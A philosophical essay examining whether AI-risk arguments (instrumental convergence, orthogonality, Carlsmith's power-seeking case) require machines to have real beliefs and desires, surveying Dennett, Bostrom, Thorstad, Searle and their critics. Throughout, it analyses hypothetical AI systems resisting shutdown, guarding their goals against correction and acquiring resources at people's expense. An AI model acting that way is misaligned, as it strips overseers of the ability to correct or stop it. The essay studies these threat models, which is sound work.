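# Do safety arguments about AI agents require beliefs and desires?

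## What beliefs and desires are, and what the safety argument claims

Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that might gather resources, avoid shutdown or work against the people who try to correct them. People who make these arguments usually speak of what such a system wants and believes. A natural objection is that machines have no desires or beliefs, so the arguments fail from the start. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire, and on how much of each argument requires them.

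Someone playing against a strong chess program does well to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces stand, and will choose its moves accordingly. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared this with predicting the machine's moves from the physical state of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), both of which are hopeless in practice for a good chess computer. The human opponent instead asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He pointed out that the predictions are the same whether the player speaks of the machine's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications.

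Dennett was careful not to suggest that we can easily drop the psychological words and keep the predictions. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read in a sense possesses its information, but the chess program must possess the position of the pieces in a stronger sense, because it uses the position to choose a move. So "information store" may just be another name for belief. The predictions also assume that the program is well designed for winning, and they fail where its design is weak.

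### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Here, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. A desire is a state that disposes a system to bring something about, given its beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses nearly the same pair: representations of what things are like, and representations of a target state to achieve (or a ranking of such states). One can have a belief or desire without thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as ordinary examples the beliefs that we have heads and that it is the 21st century, which few people ever think about.

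An agent can want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. A goal it pursues for its own sake is a final goal, and one it pursues as a means is an instrumental goal. The same goal can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise.

A belief should match the world, while a desire moves its owner to make the world match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's basket does not match his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it does not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Michael Smith later tried to turn the metaphor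 into a description of what the two states do. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that it is not so, while a desire for it to be so tends to remain and dispose its owner to bring it about.

Smith's version would make it easier to look for desires in a machine, since it mentions only what a state does. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) argues that it misclassifies some states. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan wants a team to win but loses the desire once the team starts losing, which by Smith's test makes the desire look like a belief. Requiring that the person accept the contrary perception as accurate could repair the test, but accepting it already involves believing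 something, so the definition of belief would be circular.

More recently, *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), a post on a philosophy blog, challenged the contrast itself. On its account, desires represent the value of the options under consideration, and can do so correctly or incorrectly, much as beliefs can. Only the intention that results from weighing the options has the function of changing the world, though the post makes an exception for the raw urge to move that comes with a desire. If so, some state still drives action, and an argument about AI could be restated in terms of intentions. Sobel and Copp's objection is harder to accommodate, because it suggests that nobody has a clean test for telling beliefs from desires that does not already use the terms it is supposed to explain.

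The Humean view, named after David Hume, is that belief alone does not motivate action. The belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Opponents of this view, drawing on Kant, hold that judging something to be good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. If Hume was right, a machine that represented the world perfectly but had nothing like a desire would not set out to do anything. A machine with some aim other than doing right could also learn everything about right and wrong and still pursue that aim. If his opponents are right, understanding right and wrong might itself give the machine a motive.

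If we call anything that gets an agent to act a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition, and the Humean view becomes trivially true. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare warn against defining desire so broadly. The chess program would also have desires under this definition, but we would learn nothing about the program by saying so.

### Four accounts of what a believer must have

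Philosophers disagree about what it is to have beliefs and desires, and therefore about which things have them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies the main theories to one kind of AI system. Its example comes from a simulated town called Smallville. Each inhabitant combines a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) with plain English files that record observations, plans and aims. The initial description of one inhabitant included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. This inhabitant went round the town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plan. The question for each theory is whether the inhabitant wanted to hold a party.

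On the strictest account, which Galen Strawson holds, believing or desiring anything requires consciousness. Strawson also ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. John Searle's view, that a mind depends on causal powers of the kind that brains have, is comparably demanding. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief is less strict. It counts dispositions to behave, to think and to have experiences, so a machine with the first two and no experiences would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that beliefs and desires require consciousness. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. The example has some force, though a follower of Strawson could answer that anyone who credits the aliens with beliefs tacitly credits them with experience too.

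Representationalists instead look inside the believer for a stored item with the right content that plays the right part in thought and action. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jerry Fodor set three conditions: the states can be true or false (or satisfied or not), they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology largely hold of them. The party planner easily meets these conditions, since its files contain English sentences that affect what it does. How much structure a believer needs is less clear. Some marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that guide them down to water with little oxygen. Fred Dretske thought that the magnets represent a direction but that the bacteria lack beliefs, because belief requires a network of such systems, partly acquired through learning. He regarded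 the exact boundary as a matter of terminology. On the representationalist view, whether the chess program has beliefs depends on how it works, so one program could have beliefs while another that made identical moves did not.

Functionalists define mental states such as belief by what they do. Similarly, a hard drive is anything that stores and returns data for a computer, whatever it is made of and however it works. Perception typically causes beliefs, and a belief and a desire together typically cause an intention to act. Some philosophers define belief and desire entirely through dispositions, and have to define them together. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's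 other beliefs, were true. The party planner appears to have beliefs and desires by this definition. It might not have them according to psychofunctionalism, which takes the relevant causal roles from the scientific study of human cognition, because the planner's internal workings differ so much from ours.

Interpretationism, the most permissive account, says that having beliefs and desires means behaving in a way that those beliefs and desires rationalise and predict well. In 1971 Dennett said only that it is useful to describe a chess computer as having beliefs and desires, and left open whether it really has beliefs. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour is predicted well by the intentional stance (treating it as having beliefs and desires) is a believer in the fullest sense. He accepts that this includes a sophisticated enough chess machine. The account might also include thermometers,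 so interpretationists usually require that attributing beliefs explain a system's behaviour better than a physical or engineering description would. List prefers to treat predictive success as evidence of agency rather than as its definition, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that systems like the party planner would have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Their count is fair, but it does not show which theory is true. The planner is also a favourable case, since its designers wrote its aims down in sentences. Their survey does establish that, given the same behaviour and machinery, a system can have beliefs and desires according to one respectable theory but not according to another.

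### The argument and its restatements

The safety argument can be put in four steps:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. The same means serve many different goals. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do better if it stays in operation and has more resources.
3. Such systems will therefore pursue those means.
4. Capable systems that pursue those means endanger people, who need some of the same resources and may want to switch the systems off.

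The second step leads to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with widely different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this claim its best-known wording. It does not assume a survival instinct. Dennett thought we could not suppose that unfamiliar creatures on another planet normally desire their own destruction, and he expected natural selection to have fitted them to survive. On the instrumental convergence argument, a machine with no such history could still avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish its task once somebody has turned it off.

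The argument's psychological terms are "pursue" and "goal", which can be read in at least three ways. On the mentalistic reading, the system's beliefs and desires are real mental states in the full philosophical sense. The system wants to finish its task, believes that shutdown would prevent this, and resists for that reason. A functional reading describes internal states only by their causal roles. One state tracks which actions lead to which outcomes, another selects actions by how much they further a certain outcome, and together they produce the resistance. A behavioural reading describes only what the system does, or would do, across situations. The system acts to prevent shutdown whenever shutdown would stop the task, and allows it otherwise.

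Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, comes close to the behavioural version. He notes that arguments for AI risk often rely on the goal-directed nature of agency, and he proposes to call a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. He treats this as essentially equivalent to adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program scores low on that standard because it can adapt only within chess. A language model also scores low if its answers change with irrelevant features of the prompt.

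Whether safety arguments require beliefs and desires, and how much the three versions of the argument differ, depends on the account of mind. For an interpretationist, a system that fits the behavioural restatement well enough thereby has beliefs and desires, so the argument does require them, but the requirement adds almost nothing. A functionalist will say much the same of the functional restatement. For Strawson, the versions differ greatly. If machines are not conscious, the first step of the mentalistic version is false of them, but both restatements could still be true and the danger just as great. Whichever account we choose, we can use three tests to check how much of the argument survives a restatement.

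The safety argument is largely about situations that nobody has yet observed, in systems more capable than those people have tested. A behavioural restatement covers these situations because it includes what a system would do in them, but somebody still has to give a reason for thinking that the pattern of behaviour will hold there. In chess, for example, an opponent cannot predict what a program will do in a new position from a record of its past moves alone, but can do so by assuming that the program is trying to win.

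The restatement should still identify which goal the system pursues. Someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may not have known that it was raining, or may like getting wet. Similarly, the party planner's invitations fit both the goal of holding a party and the goal of doing whatever its description specifies. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, accept that several interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, with no fact that settles which is right. Some of this vagueness is compatible with the third step of the argument, which is supposed to hold for many goals, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether a particular system has the goal they intended.

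A final question is whether we can still tell from the restatement what would change the conduct. List gives a useful standard. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. When someone raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote yes passes this test. An exact pattern of firing in the brain is too specific to pass, since a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm. If a system resists shutdown only as a means of finishing a task, taking the task away should end the resistance, but the resistance will remain if the system has come to pursue its own continuation as a final goal.

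## Where beliefs and desires enter the informal argument

### Drives and reasons

In an early version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a system that seeks goals will tend to model its own workings and improve itself. A self-improving system will tend to clarify its goals and turn them into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system ranks higher. It will then tend to protect that function from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources.

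Defined this way, a drive is not a mental state, just as iron's tendency to rust unless someone paints it is not a desire to rust. But Omohundro explained the drives in terms of what systems would want. In his *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), for example, he said that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide which to play, and a utility function lets it weigh one against the other. The word "want" is unnecessary here, since any system with two tasks needs some way to choose between them. The word "goal" is harder to drop, because Omohundro derived the tendencies for systems that already pursue goals.

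Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that a person can sometimes resist by willpower. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, since not filing causes trouble that interferes with their other aims, but we would not normally say they have a drive to file. *Instrumental succession*, a later paper, reports similar complaints about Omohundro's "want" and "try", although it treats his drives as dispositions and not as conscious or psychological mechanisms.

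Bostrom's correction removes feeling from the account, but his example still involves some thinking, since people file their taxes because they know what will happen if they don't. A tendency in Omohundro's sense could have other origins, such as a habit that a designer built in. Omohundro's definition is therefore closer to a restatement in terms of behaviour, while Bostrom's talk of instrumental reasons suits a system that can work out what its goal requires.

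### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is meant to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good of its own accord. It is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom did not suggest that it would be easy to give a machine whichever goal we like.

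The Humean view supports the thesis, because it implies that knowing what is good need not motivate a machine. But Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Somebody might also build a system with no clear functional analogue of beliefs and desires. Bostrom suggested "optimization process" as a more neutral name for such a system. The thesis would still hold if its builders could make it pursue any given final goal.

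Bostrom therefore explicitly allowed for a dangerous machine that neither believes nor wants anything. Whether such a machine is possible depends on the account of mind. Interpretationists would attribute beliefs and desires to any system that pursues a goal well across many situations. Psychofunctionalists can easily accept Bostrom's machine, since it need not have the human-like workings that they think beliefs and desires require. Both camps would expect it to behave the same way. Bostrom gave no example of such a machine, though, and he still described it as "motivated", which here can mean little more than that it reliably steers towards a certain outcome.

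Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defended the thesis against the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They had pointed out that a superintelligent machine would by definition also be very good at ethical reasoning, and asked why it would not reflect on its goals and revise them. One possibility they raised was that it would revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones. Häggström dismissed this as a contradiction, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve. He called the theory of AI "operational and functionalistic", and he used the word "goal" without assuming that the machine feels anything.

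### From useful means to pursued means

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom asserted the first and inferred the second from it. Some later writers state only the first. For example, Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, takes the thesis to be that a wide range of ends have common means.

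Goal Realization does not require a mind, because the claim is just as plausible if we replace "final goal" with "outcome". For example, a data centre with more electricity can calculate more digits of pi or send more spam, whether or not anything in it wants to.

Goal Pursuit requires a link between the usefulness of electricity and what the machine does. Bostrom's link is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would serve its goal, and to act accordingly. The state that lets the agent notice this functions as a belief, and the state that leads it to act functions as a desire.

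A system could also do what is useful without recognising that it is useful. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom mentioned the larva as a case where less intelligence is the better strategy. The larva does not have to recognise that this behaviour is useful, because natural selection has built it in. But built-in behaviour is reliable only in situations similar to the ones that shaped it.

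In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg discuss a game in which a computer scores points when its character saves sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. The physicist Max Tegmark had described the computer as acquiring a desire to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has merely learned which sequence of moves gives the highest score, and that it would not avoid other predators in the maze. They may be wrong about some programs that learn to play such games, and one could test this by adding another predator, such as a bear. Goal Pursuit requires a system that would avoid the bear. Nobody has yet tried to switch off a superintelligent machine, so a learned sequence of moves gives us no reason to expect that such a machine would resist.

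Thorstad's own objection to the inference is that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The safety argument therefore requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such widely useful means to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. This is a claim about the relative strength of desires. In functional terms, the claim is that the machine will usually take an action that brings it more resources at the expense of people.

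Thorstad doubts that developers will build machines with such lopsided priorities. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best language model, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as evidence that language models understand morality well enough not to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs.

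The model's answer is reasonable evidence that it has something like a belief that giving people tumours is wrong. Whether it would act on that belief if it had a laboratory and a deadline depends on something like a desire. A Humean thinks the model could have either one without the other, whereas someone who thinks that moral judgments motivate by themselves would find the answer more reassuring. Thorstad says that the model responded to the competing aims as well as identifying them, but it responded only by producing more text.

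### What it takes to promote a goal

Goal Realization may not require a mind, but it does require some account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument to show where the account is needed:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
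2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise. Someone who wants to stay dry has no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes, because it will not help. He argues that the second premise fails on both accounts of promotion he considers, one based on probability and the other on fit. He concludes that we should not worry about such arguments unless somebody supplies a better account.

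Bostrom himself writes that certain things increase the chances that the agent will achieve its goal, but whether they do depends on what they are compared with. Seizing the world's computers might make the sand-counting machine more likely to succeed than doing nothing would, but perhaps not more likely than going to the beach and starting to count.

It also matters whether the chances depend on the facts or on the agent's information. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that all 32 meet the specification, as long as it had no better use for those resources. If the paperclips are fine, the extra checks do nothing for the goal and are worthwhile only because the machine is not completely certain. The argument therefore needs a belief-like state, a degree of confidence, even before we consider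 what the machine will do. It needs no such state for the data centre's electricity, which makes the outcomes more likely whatever anyone thinks.

Even if Sharadin's second premise is true, his conclusion is only about what agents have reason to do. Predicting what they will do also requires the mechanism that Goal Pursuit requires. For his purposes, Sharadin treats goals, desires and ends as interchangeable, and he calls this harmless. I agree for an argument about reasons, but it is less harmless when the argument is about conduct, because a goal that a system has only nominally would not affect what it does.

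### Planning and strategic awareness

Joe Carlsmith described this mechanism in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad summarises the argument in six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe.

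Most of the psychology is in the premises about misalignment and seeking power, and Carlsmith's definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness are meant to make it precise. The first two premises involve psychology only through the word "agentic", and the last two are mostly about what happens to people and how bad it would be.

An agentic planner pursues objectives by using models of the world to make plans and then acting on those plans. It does not have to run a literal planning algorithm, and the Alignment Newsletter's summary points out that human cognition would count. A planner is strategically aware if its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Loosely, it could work out the consequences of resisting its own shutdown as reliably as a person could, and it uses the same models to plan.

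The definition is functional because it requires a system to use the models. A system that could write a good essay on resisting shutdown but never used that knowledge to decide what to do would not qualify. The definition doesn't require consciousness, so even a follower of Strawson could agree that a machine satisfies it.

Carlsmith relaxed the definition further by counting systems that are "close enough to make no predictive difference". A machine with no real models or plans would then qualify if we could predict its behaviour equally well by assuming that it had them. This nearly restates the definition in terms of behaviour. Which systems qualify depends on which predictions we include. A machine that had memorised good responses to every test might be indistinguishable from a planner until it met an untested situation. If "no predictive difference" covers new situations too, we need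 a reason to think the resemblance will continue, and the most obvious one is that the machine really does plan.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives, so his definition is not purely behavioural either. Suppose an engineer is coming to switch off a warehouse robot, and the robot is blocking the door. Fixing a wheel will solve the problem if the robot is there because the wheel has jammed, but not if it is blocking the door because it has parcels left to deliver. The robot's behaviour is the same either way, so to tell the two explanations apart we need the word "objectives", or a full account of what the robot would do in other situations.

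Other proponents set aside the question of whether AI systems really have goals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* treats it as reasonable to say that a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, as long as this helps us predict what the car will do. This is close to Dennett's view of the chess computer.

### Protecting a goal from change

Resisting a change of goal seems to take more self-knowledge than resisting shutdown. To have a reason to resist shutdown, a machine only has to predict that it cannot finish its task once it is off. To have a reason to protect its goal, it must also predict how changing the goal would affect what it does later. According to the paper *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a system that protects its goal in this way must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to predict that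 an action will alter that function.

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to keep its present final goals because it is more likely to promote them in the future if it still has them then. He thinks keeping the same goals could matter more to software than survival does, since a program can copy itself or move to another machine. He also allows that an agent might change its final goals in some cases. It might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it, or delete a part of its utility function that takes too many resources to store and will almost never make a difference.

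Häggström describes the reasoning from the machine's side. A machine that maximises paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. The outcome is different if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a pile of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Switching then means more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal.

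The machine makes both decisions by predicting how many paperclips would result. To preserve its goal, it has to predict that editing a certain part of its program would lead to fewer paperclips, just as it predicts that being switched off would. It does not have to value the goal for its own sake, or even recognise anything as its goal. Goal preservation therefore requires a system to represent part of itself, but not to have much of a self-image.

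Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Proponents of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. The three argue that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

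Southan posted *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter simplified an example from it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and does not paint on the second, when she no longer has it. When was she irrational?

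The commenter answers that the agent was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that keeping the goal was necessary for getting one. The paper's reply to this kind of objection is that an agent who still has a goal cannot yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it, and once she has abandoned it, the goal is no longer hers. The commenter's argument seems stronger to me. Someone who wants to catch a train tomorrow and throws away her only ticket tonight is already neglecting a necessary means, although she has not yet missed the train.

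Another way to put the disagreement is to ask which goals an agent uses to evaluate the future. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, Vₜ the agent's values at that time, and V₀ its values at the moment of choosing. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

and so judges every future state by its present values. It will usually protect them. A different agent maximises the expected value of

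Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)

and so judges each state by whatever values it will have at the time. This agent has no reason to keep its present values, and would do well to replace them with values that are very easy to satisfy. If Marian were like this, she could decide to want the wall exactly as it is.

Seth Herd, another commenter, objected that the paper describes a goal that is not a desire. In his view, a goal normally comes with mechanisms that lead a system to choose whatever it expects will achieve the goal, and these would also prevent it from choosing to abandon the goal. Southan replied to such objections that the paper has a narrow target and does not predict that AI systems will change their goals. He found it plausible that developers might build systems with self-preserving preferences. But he pointed out that an argument about such systems would be narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted,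 since they meant their claims to cover almost any superintelligence.

A functional restatement avoids the timing problem because it doesn't rely on any claim about rationality. If a system selects actions by how well they are likely to serve its present goal, and it can foresee the effects of changing that goal, it will tend to resist the change. An engineer trying to update the system faces this resistance whether or not it would be irrational for the system to accept the change. The restatement has the limitation Southan named. It covers only systems that select actions in this way, and somebody has to show that a given system is one of them.

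### Where new desires come from

Bostrom used the distinction between belief and desire to argue that a machine could become very intelligent without becoming good. Jebari and Lundborg use the same distinction to argue that a specialised machine could become very intelligent and still not be a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different kinds of situation. They want to rule out a scenario, which they attribute to Bostrom's later work, in which a program built for a narrow job becomes a general agent simply by getting better at processing information.

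In the informal argument, beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach but does not supply one. Desire is defined as a disposition to act on one's beliefs, much as Stalnaker defines it, and both states are attributed, following Dennett, wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad.

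Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself. They say that AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but nothing unrelated to the board. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Experience can confirm a belief directly, as when someone looks out of the window to check whether it is raining. It cannot confirm a desire in this way.
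2. An agent therefore acquires new desires only from desires it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. An unproductive desire cannot produce a more productive one.
4. So a specialised agent cannot become a general agent by its own efforts, however much it learns.

Much depends on how we describe AlphaZero's desire. Jebari and Lundborg deny that it wants to win chess matches, because if it did, and had adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. But AlphaZero has no beliefs about people, so its behavior so far is equally compatible with wanting to win matches while knowing only about chess. Saying that it wants to win and saying that it doesn't would lead to different predictions only if it learned about the wider world, which is the situation in dispute.

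The way AlphaZero works supports Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion. The program chooses moves by evaluating board positions, so it cannot evaluate a conversation with a potential opponent. Their conclusion depends on this design, and a record of the program's games would not be enough to establish it. The design would also distinguish AlphaZero from a machine that Müller and Cannon imagine, which wants to win at Go and considers robbing a bank to bribe its human opponent. That machine is dangerous because it cares about winning by any means in the real world.

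The second step of the argument allows for outside influences, such as training. During training, an algorithm chosen by the developers adjusts a system's internal settings so that its outputs score better. The system can acquire new dispositions this way without deriving them from an earlier desire. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to pursue the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody had wanted it to do this, and it did not arrive at this behavior by reasoning from an earlier desire.

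Jebari and Lundborg consider natural selection, which gave animals productive desires. They treat it as a kind of external programmer and add that evolutionary methods are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them towards particular traits. But AI developers do guide training, and they can train a single system on many different tasks. A disposition that helps with many of those tasks is likely to be what Jebari and Lundborg call productive. Their argument may show that getting better at chess will not make AlphaZero start making paperclips, but it does not rule out that further training could give a system broader desires, including ones its developers failed to notice.

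Jebari and Lundborg also describe a machine that has a productive desire from the start, to produce pig iron from iron ore, but has so little intelligence at first that its makers don't see the danger. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove them. Jebari and Lundborg think that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build such a machine, though they leave a thorough case against this scenario for elsewhere. Some developers do want general agents. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has been open about its plan to create systems that can "join the workforce", and a system with desires as narrow as AlphaZero's would not be very useful as an employee.

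## Must the motives be real, or is behaviour enough?

Most of the writers discussed so far are willing to say that a machine has a goal if this helps us predict what it will do. John Searle was not. In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and of a book by Luciano Floridi. Searle argued that superintelligent computers would not rise up and kill us by themselves, because they would have no real motive for doing anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

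1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Nothing that lacks consciousness has real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. Superintelligent computers would be a danger to us by themselves only if they had a real motive for destroying us.
4. So superintelligent computers are not a danger to us by themselves.

The words "by themselves" matter, since Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise.

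### Searle's case

Searle was already famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. His replies are good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything.

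In the review he also distinguished things that exist whatever we think of them, such as mountains, from things that depend on our attitudes, such as money. He put machine computation in the second group. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding takes place whether or not anyone else interprets it that way. A pocket calculator goes through electrical changes that count as adding only because a conscious person can interpret them as adding.

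Searle thought an artificial brain could be conscious, but only if it reproduced whatever powers make a living brain conscious. An artificial heart pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart does not. He left open how much of the brain's chemistry an artificial brain would need. A blog post, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), treats the role of chemistry as the real question and the point about calculators as a quibble over words. If a machine made of circuits were arguing with us, it would hardly matter whether we called this computation.

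Searle also considered the reply that appropriate behaviour might be enough. He thought it was enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, it does not matter whether it is conscious. But the fear of a maliciously motivated superintelligence depends on the motive being real, and according to Searle, it could not be real without consciousness.

This answer supports the claim that unconscious machines have no real motives, but Searle still needs to explain why a machine that can fly people to Chicago without real motives could not also destroy them without any. Bostrom's machines are not malicious, so the word "maliciously" does not supply the explanation, although it seems to.

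### Three replies

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepted for the sake of argument that computers have no conscious experience and no real desires, but denied that this makes them safe. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour that a human brain produces. Such a copy would contain computational structures that function as beliefs and desires. Häggström called these z-beliefs and z-desires, after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Since a person can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league, or to want to wipe out humanity, a copy of her brain can form the matching z-belief or z-desire.

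The copied brain shows only that a dangerous machine without real motives is possible. The copy would also have z-scruples, and few of the people it might be copied from want to wipe out humanity. Häggström's second example is closer to the machines that worry Bostrom. A chess program scores the positions it considers, using a formula whose settings it adjusts by playing many fast games against itself. These settings may come to favour positions in which both rooks stand on the c-file behind certain pawns. The program will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent has to deal with the same moves whether we call this tendency a desire or a z-desire. Häggström asks why a machine that makes paperclips could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

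The chess program's preference for the c-file comes from its training, like the key-collecting agent's habit. The paperclip machine in Bostrom's story, by contrast, works out that people will get in its way. A closer parallel would be a program that gives up a knight because it has calculated that this leads to checkmate. Chess programs do that too, and Searle agreed that they can win without being conscious, so the difference between the two cases does not help him.

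Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, rejected the same premise more bluntly. He argued that the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour and that consciousness is irrelevant to it. He pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. Searle could accept this, since he never denied that an unconscious machine can have an accident. Hibbard's other examples are more difficult for Searle. For instance, a computer that acts to win people's approval might change the people so that they approve of whatever it does. This would be a serious harm even though the computer has no ill will.

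The third reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI argues that Searle answered a scenario Bostrom never proposed, in which machines become human-like enough to resent us. Bostrom's machines treat people as resources or competitors simply by carrying out the plans that rank highest. Bostrom had written that his definition of superintelligence was noncommittal about conscious experience. He also thought that a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), but that the question seemed irrelevant to his book's concerns. MIRI notes that Searle mentioned neither passage.

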